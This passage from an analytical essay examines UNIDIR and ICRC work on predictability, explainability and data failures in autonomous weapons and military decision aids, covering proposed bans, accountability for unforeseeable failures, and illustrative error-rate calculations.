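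Wood adds that longer explanations have problems too. A short explanation may omit the detail that caused the mistake, while a full one may take more time and technical training to understand than a soldier has. The husky example shows that heatmaps can mislead, but finding out how often they mislead soldiers would require trials with real operators. Engineers can use an imperfect explanation as a clue and test it further, but an operator who has to approve a strike within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

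### Five avenues for action

The 2020 report ends with five "avenues for action". The summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists them:

- adopt a common vocabulary and framing for the two properties;
- explore civilian work on predictable and understandable AI;
- study the factors that determine the appropriate level of each;
- develop standard metrics to grade them;
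- assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and prepare them for its unpredictability.

These are mostly proposals for research, as one would expect from an institute that serves governments with opposing views. The metrics look the hardest to develop. Since understandability varies from person to person, a weapon's grade would mean little unless it specified the operator's training, the setting and the time available.

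A common vocabulary has also been slow to develop. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Branka Marijan finds that governance debates treat "transparency" as a mixture of explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and that participants understand it differently.

### Should states ban unpredictable weapons?

In May 2021, eight months after Holland Michel's report, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It meant weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.

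The scope of such a ban depends on which kind of unpredictability it covers. If Holland Michel is right that every autonomous weapon has some operational unpredictability, a ban on that kind would cover them all, including ship-defence guns, whose crews cannot know in advance which missile will arrive or when the gun will fire. A ban on technical unpredictability would mainly cover weapons that perform erratically, which a competent weapon review should reject anyway.

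The Red Cross chose effects, which avoids both problems. A gun whose exact moment of firing is unknown may still have foreseeable effects if only missiles can trigger it and the sea around the ship is empty. The words "or manner of use" also matter, because the radar-hunting drone might be lawful over open water and prohibited over a town. The ban would probably affect weapons that search large areas for a long time, are used among civilians, or keep learning after launch. The July 2026 draft in Geneva also tied its prohibition to effects.

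In a related objection to Holland Michel's tunnel example, Wood argues that commanders who send soldiers into a tunnel do not know exactly what the soldiers will do either. Wood thinks the useful question is whether people can predict what a system will do given what it encounters. This is a fair correction to any argument that treats operational unpredictability as a defect in itself, but it does not remove the problem of effects. The operators of the radar-hunting drone know what it will do when it encounters a radar, but they still cannot judge the harm to bystanders they know nothing about.

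Opponents can also argue that such a ban would repeat existing law. Kwik and Van Engers hold that the law already rules out a weapon with more than a remote chance of behaving unforeseeably. An express rule would still give reviewers in different countries the same question to answer. Its weak point is the word "sufficiently", which leaves each government to decide how much foresight is enough. What counts as "sufficient" predictability was still an open question when UNIDIR brought Holland Michel and the roboticist Aude Billard together for an online event in September 2021.

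The campaign group Article 36 has suggested a different test, a legal requirement of explicability. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that this requirement would rule out certain kinds of system and give weapon reviewers something to examine. The tank-finding drone might pass a test of foreseeable effects in its familiar desert but fail this one, because nobody can explain its choices. A state that adopted the explicability test would have to give up some weapons with good records. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far commanders can rely on a record alone.

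### Do commanders need explanations?

Kwik and Van Engers argue that a fully opaque weapon would make many duties under humanitarian law difficult or impossible to fulfil. Reviewers could not guarantee its reliability, commanders could not take proper precautions, and investigators could not trace the cause of a violation. They conclude that a state using such a weapon could not fully comply with the existing rules, although no treaty specifically prohibits opaque AI. They accept that making AI interpretable takes time and money and sometimes reduces performance, and that better performance might save lives.

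They think it unrealistic to expect anyone to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, and say that a commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Most of the explaining should happen during design and testing, with the results passed on as instructions.

Wood is more sceptical of explanations in the field. Many autonomous weapons in service use little or no AI, so there is no opaque reasoning to explain. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanation during the attack. A list prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might encounter. When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood fears that a plausible explanation could lead an army to believe that anyone with some general training can operate it.

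Wood would instead have soldiers work with a particular system for a long time, as a handler does with a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood's own dog, Buddy, sniffs in six ways that Wood can tell apart but a stranger could not, even with written instructions. Wood also cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 civilians. Wood blames poor cooperation between people and machines, and thinks explainable software would not have prevented it.

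The comparison with dogs is helpful but has limits. A handler usually watches the dog at work, while an army may want autonomous weapons for places where it has no radio contact. A dog's habits change slowly, but one software update can quickly alter every copy of a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may change after deployment and misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Wood leaves aside systems that learn in the field, which a handler would find hardest to know.

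Both sides want engineers to have explanations, and neither expects a commander to study a neural network before an attack. They disagree mainly about weapons that perform well but that nobody, including their designers, can interpret. Kwik and Van Engers would keep such weapons out of service, while Wood would consider using them if trials were thorough and the handlers knew them well. Both sides rely on legal and philosophical argument, without a trial comparing handlers who receive explanations with handlers who do not. Tested reliability seems a reasonable basis for a commander's decision when conditions closely match the tests, but it is a poor basis for an investigation because a weapon's average performance does not explain why a particular strike went wrong.

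Another objection is that people are black boxes too. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, points out that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. That is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no soldier meets. But investigators can question a soldier and compare the answers with those of other witnesses, and armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, much more than they have of how neural networks fail.

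Military writers were still divided in 2025. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, suggest that companies could keep their systems closed to the general market but let trusted governments audit them under strict contracts. This would help weapon reviewers more than soldiers, and Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that modern AI is becoming harder to verify. Another article in the same online magazine, War on the Rocks, argues that the best solutions may be opaque because they depart from human habits of thought. It cites a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could practise millions of times. A commander has no comparable way to find out whether a strange recommendation is brilliant or wrong.

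*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, gives another reason not to base trust on reliability alone. In a combat unit, understanding is spread across people, tools and surroundings, and AI changes the division of work among them. A reliable component can therefore make a unit worse at its job if nobody notices what people have stopped checking.

Lawyers have not settled whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raised the question after a conference held by US Cyber Command in April 2026. Courts have judged older weapons by where their munitions land, which suggests that such a process can. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate in the attacks on Zagreb because its users could not direct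 it at specific targets there. An opaque drone could pass such a test. But testers can measure a rocket's spread on a range because it follows from physics, while the errors of a drone's classifier may depend on a feature of the scene that nobody thought to vary.

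## Holland Michel on data failures in weapons and decision aids

*Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's second UNIDIR report, published on 17 May 2021, is about failures that nobody thought to test for. Holland Michel (2021) explains that an autonomous system acts on data it collects from its surroundings, and performs as intended only if those data are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to build and test it. Battlefields are harsh and changeable, and the people on them try to deceive each other, so armies cannot always expect the performance they saw in tests. Some failures will be inevitable but impossible to anticipate, and Holland Michel calls these "known unknowns".

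### Four kinds of bad data

Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems: incomplete, low-quality or false data, and differences between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use.

Some people have suggested that fully autonomous weapons should attack only other machines. Holland Michel replied, in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, that such a weapon might still target people if it collected incomplete data about a building.

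Data quality suffers when dust, smoke or vibration obscures or damages a sensor. Holland Michel told *The Economist* that, in a particular light, a single speck of dust might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one. Law in Action excerpted the article in *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*.

False data often come from an enemy. Popular Science describes a hypothetical robot scout that takes its location from a nearby phone mast. An adversary feeds it wrong information, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Researchers have fooled civilian systems in similar ways. One team put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Another team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and image-recognition software identified it as an iPod.

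Even without enemy interference or dirt, a system can fail when the conditions it meets differ from those it was developed for. *The Economist* noted that software trained to recognise Russian uniforms will be less reliable with Chinese ones. A camera system developed in desert glare may misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.

The four kinds overlap. For example, dust lowers the quality of an image and also makes it unlike the clean images used in development. Several of the examples are imagined, and the tape and the apple come from experiments on civilian software, so they show what can happen but not how often. In one real military example, from October 2020, an executive of a sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles. In the company's own video, it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical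 targets.

### Why failure is certain but its form is not

Failure can be almost certain even when each particular failure is unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 unusual circumstances would each make a system fail, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of arising on any mission, independently of the others. The chance that a mission meets none of them is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, so roughly two missions in five go wrong. Over ten missions, the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. Yet each circumstance has only about a 1% chance of arising in those ten missions, and in practice nobody has a complete list of them.

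More testing helps only up to a point. If testers drive 1,000 civilian vehicles past a sensor and it flags none of them, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 30 mistakes among 10,000 vehicles. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and weather in use resemble those in the test, so a test in sunshine, even one with no errors, doesn't show how often the sensor will make mistakes in fog.

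In another invented example, a system watches a road that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones. It flags 9 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10 of the civilian ones, or 1%, so the crew receives 19 alerts and 10 are false. Then dust raises the false-alarm rate to 5%. With the same traffic, the system now flags 50 civilian vehicles and the same 9 military ones, so 50 of its 59 alerts are false. The share of correct alerts has fallen from 47% to 15%. The real result would probably be worse, because dust would also hide some of the military vehicles.

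The crew sees only that the number of alerts has tripled, which could be due to dust on the lens or the arrival of an enemy column.

### Reviews, commanders and blame

A legal reviewer who tests this system in clear air will record an error rate of 1%. Spazian and colleagues, drawing partly on *Known Unknowns*, say that current test methods are poorly suited to finding the weaknesses of autonomous systems, estimating how likely they are, or measuring reliability, and cannot ensure that operators can respond when something goes wrong. Holland Michel's report also supports looking at the whole weapon, including its sensors and controls, because a dirty lens can cause a wrong identification even when the software has no fault.

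A commander's duty of care depends heavily on what the reviewers found. Popular Science points out that if tests had revealed that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers would know to look for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and no test had included radiators, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. In the road example, a commander who knew about the dust could have someone check every alert or stop using the system until the air cleared.

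This leads to what Spazian and colleagues call the "known unknowns" paradox. If a careful review gave an army no specific reason to expect a data problem, the army had no duty to prepare for it, and nobody could reasonably blame its officers for the resulting harm. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and this knowledge might itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Speaking to Popular Science, Holland Michel asked how states can guarantee accountability when a weapon has failure points that existing tests could not have found.

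The paradox is less severe if the law requires a commander to have foreseen only the risk of failure, not its exact cause. A driver who speeds on an icy road is to blame for a crash even without knowing which bend would cause it. Similarly, a commander who sends a weapon into conditions that nobody has tested accepts an obvious risk. Blame is harder to assign when the conditions seemed to match the tests. Excusing every unforeseen failure would also reward poor testing, since an army that looked for fewer faults would have fewer warnings.

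### Remedies and their limits

Holland Michel considers technical and policy solutions in *Known Unknowns*. Spazian and colleagues warn that technical measures may not be fully effective and may introduce new risks, a point they take from UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents.

One such measure is redundancy. Suppose the system on the dusty road gets a second sensor and raises an alert only when both sensors agree. If each wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, only two or three of the 1,000 will trigger an alert. But if the dust affects both sensors in the same way, the number stays at 50. Requiring agreement could also cause the system to miss more military vehicles. A backup makes the system more complex and may encourage operators to trust it too readily.

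Engineers can also inspect and change the software's code, but UNIDIR doubted in 2016 that this would reliably prevent hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, especially those that optimise themselves.

Developers could collect more data, including images of dusty roads, which is probably the most useful response to a known problem. Holland Michel (2023) explains why this fix does not last in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for Chatham House. The data must match the place where the system is used, and even records from a hospital in another part of the same country can make a medical system less accurate. Data that were once representative also stop being so as the world changes, which engineers call "distribution shift". An army that retrains its weapons in response may have to review them again.

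Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US military certify AI systems before it awards a contract. Each system would come with a standard "model card" listing the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The group regards brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators cannot fix later. A card cannot list undiscovered failures, but it could help a buyer notice that the training data contain no dusty roads, and it would give investigators the record they would need of who knew what.

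### Do autonomous weapons fail differently?

In the press release for the report, Holland Michel acknowledged that all complex weapons fail, but said autonomous systems were unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (UNIDIR, 2021).

Inevitable failures are not unique to these systems. UNIDIR's 2016 paper said that any complex, hazardous technology carries unintended risk. Bad data were already a problem for older weapons, since a guided missile given the wrong coordinates will hit the wrong building.

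The range of possible failures is a better argument. Testers can list most of what affects a shell in flight, such as wind, temperature and the condition of the barrel, whereas anything that appears in front of a camera can affect a weapon that interprets its images. This difference is large for some autonomous weapons but small for others, such as a ship-defence gun that reacts to fast objects over an empty sea, so "unique" overstates it.

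Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers make mistakes too. According to the *Economist* article in Law in Action, a commission set up by the US Congress predicted in March 2021 that such weapons would eventually distinguish targets better than people can. UNIDIR has noted that there could be a moral obligation to use a weapon that reduces overall harm.

The reply is strong when somebody has measured both error rates in the same conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that soldiers watching the road wrongly flag 3% of civilian vehicles in clear air and 4% in dust. For every 1,000 civilian vehicles, the soldiers then make 30 mistakes in clear air and 40 in dust, while the machine makes 10 and 50. Overall the machine makes fewer mistakes if fewer than two-thirds of days are dusty. An army could do better still by using the machine on clear days and soldiers on dusty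 ones, but only if it had discovered the effect of dust beforehand.

Averages also don't show how mistakes cluster. Unlike soldiers, who differ from one another, identical copies of a program can make the same mistake on the same day across an entire front. Holland Michel added in 2023 that sophisticated AI often fails in ways no intelligent person would, which makes it hard to judge by the standards regulators use for people or for predictable machine parts.

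Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, draws on evidence from self-driving car crashes in San Francisco. Companies must report these crashes to the US road safety regulator if some form of autonomy was engaged. An analysis of the reports found four general types of crash, including cases in which the car failed to detect something. Outsiders have no comparable record for autonomous weapons because states do not have to publish their weapon reviews.

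The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which published the study, expects weapons to share the cars' problems, including "latent failure modes" similar to Holland Michel's known unknowns. It calls generative AI and AI agents highly unsuitable for weapons, but prefers strict governance and testing to bans because AI has so many civilian uses. Those uses make a ban on the technology impractical, but they are a weak argument against banning particular weapons, since states have banned blinding laser weapons while still allowing other uses of lasers.

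### Data as a matter for governance

A 2019 UNIDIR primer noted that discussions of military machine learning had focused much more on algorithms than on data, according to a UNIDIR publications list (2021). It followed data through creation, collection, organisation and use, and examined what could damage the data in a conflict.

More recent work also addresses who should be allowed to hold the data. In *Bytes and Battles*, a study for a Canadian think tank, UNIDIR researcher Afina treats data governance as part of responsible military AI. Afina looks for lessons in civilian practice and considers the problems of data with both civilian and military uses. Privacy International argues in *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a binding treaty should include strong data protection. The group fears that these weapons will combine military data with biometric, commercial and social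 media data, and make mass surveillance normal even in peacetime.

These concerns conflict with the obvious remedy for data failures. An army that wants its weapons to recognise civilians more reliably has a reason to collect more information about civilians. Holland Michel had described this conflict in 2023, writing that large, detailed datasets are good for training AI but can reveal sensitive facts about people even when each entry is anonymous. Collecting more data could also make systems easier to sabotage, because attackers who break into a central store might "poison" the data so that every system trained on them performs badly.

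### The assumptions behind AI policy

In the Chatham House paper, which covers both civilian and military policy, Holland Michel examined national AI strategies and challenged four of their assumptions: that AI is intelligent, that more data make better AI, that states are in a race, and that engineers can build ethics into a machine. He argues that these claims dominate because contrary evidence does not dislodge them. In his view, they also tend to serve a small group of powerful interests, and policies based on them are more likely to cause harm.

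Holland Michel recommends that governments assess the risks of a proposed system before anyone develops it. If there is evidence that a system would increase the risks to some groups, he wants further study before real-world tests. He would also give AI's failures more weight than its successes, and he calls it misleading to treat benefits as able to offset risks. For example, the efficiency gained from fraud detection is not comparable to the harm of a false accusation.

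That last argument is hard to apply to war, because the rule of proportionality already requires commanders to compare civilian harm with military advantage, which are at least as different from each other. Some of the paper's evidence is also out of date. In 2023 Holland Michel wrote that AI could imitate only narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks, which is no longer true of the leading models. His argument about data has held up better, because even a very capable model can be given false or incomplete data about a street.

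The supposed race matters most for weapons. The US commission that predicted better-than-human targeting also opposed a worldwide ban, partly because it thought Russia and China would cheat. Holland Michel answers that a state in a hurry may adopt AI in ways that do not serve the common good. He extended the criticism in a November 2023 article for the website Just Security, which, according to the Carnegie Council, argues that the case for "AI for democracy" rests on misguided and possibly dangerous assumptions. Neither argument removes the fear that a rival will cheat, which is a question of how to verify compliance.

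### From weapons to decision aids

Before writing his UNIDIR reports, Holland Michel was already interested in software that does not itself fire weapons. In January 2020 he published "The Killer Algorithms Nobody's Talking About" in *Foreign Policy*, about autonomy in the stages of targeting before an attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues published UNIDIR's study of decision aids later that year.

*Known Unknowns* connects the two subjects because bad data can mislead people as well as weapons. Holland Michel asked readers of Popular Science to imagine a reconnaissance drone that receives false data and reports that civilians are very unlikely to be in a target area. Soldiers make the final decision, but they base it on the report without knowing that it is wrong, and they may have no time to check.

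If the analyst in the road example has one hour to check the alerts before an officer approves any strikes, the 19 alerts in clear air leave about three minutes for each. In dust, there are 59 alerts, so the analyst has only about one minute for each, even though more of them are false.

Holland Michel returned to the subject in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on decision aids, which he calls "decision support systems". He based it on interviews and research and presented it in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to Geneva Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024). He mainly argues that these tools often strongly influence the people who make decisions, though the tools do not make decisions themselves. Their limitations therefore matter for the law, which governs the human decisions that lead to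 the use of force.

The strength of the influence probably varies a great deal, since Persi Paoli and colleagues had noted both blind trust and outright rejection among users. Measuring it would require trials in which officers judge the same targets with and without the software, including some that the software gets wrong.

Armed forces have not waited for such trials. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans. It is unclear from this total how many of the targets AI helped select, or how many were mistakes. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders are most interested in these tools for planning whole operations, where they must combine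 a lot of information quickly. They add that armed forces need to understand the tools' limitations before relying on them.

According to Foreign Policy, militaries are likely to adopt AI agents over the next few years, for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations. If one agent uses another's mistaken assessment as data, the error could pass through several stages of planning before a person could notice it.
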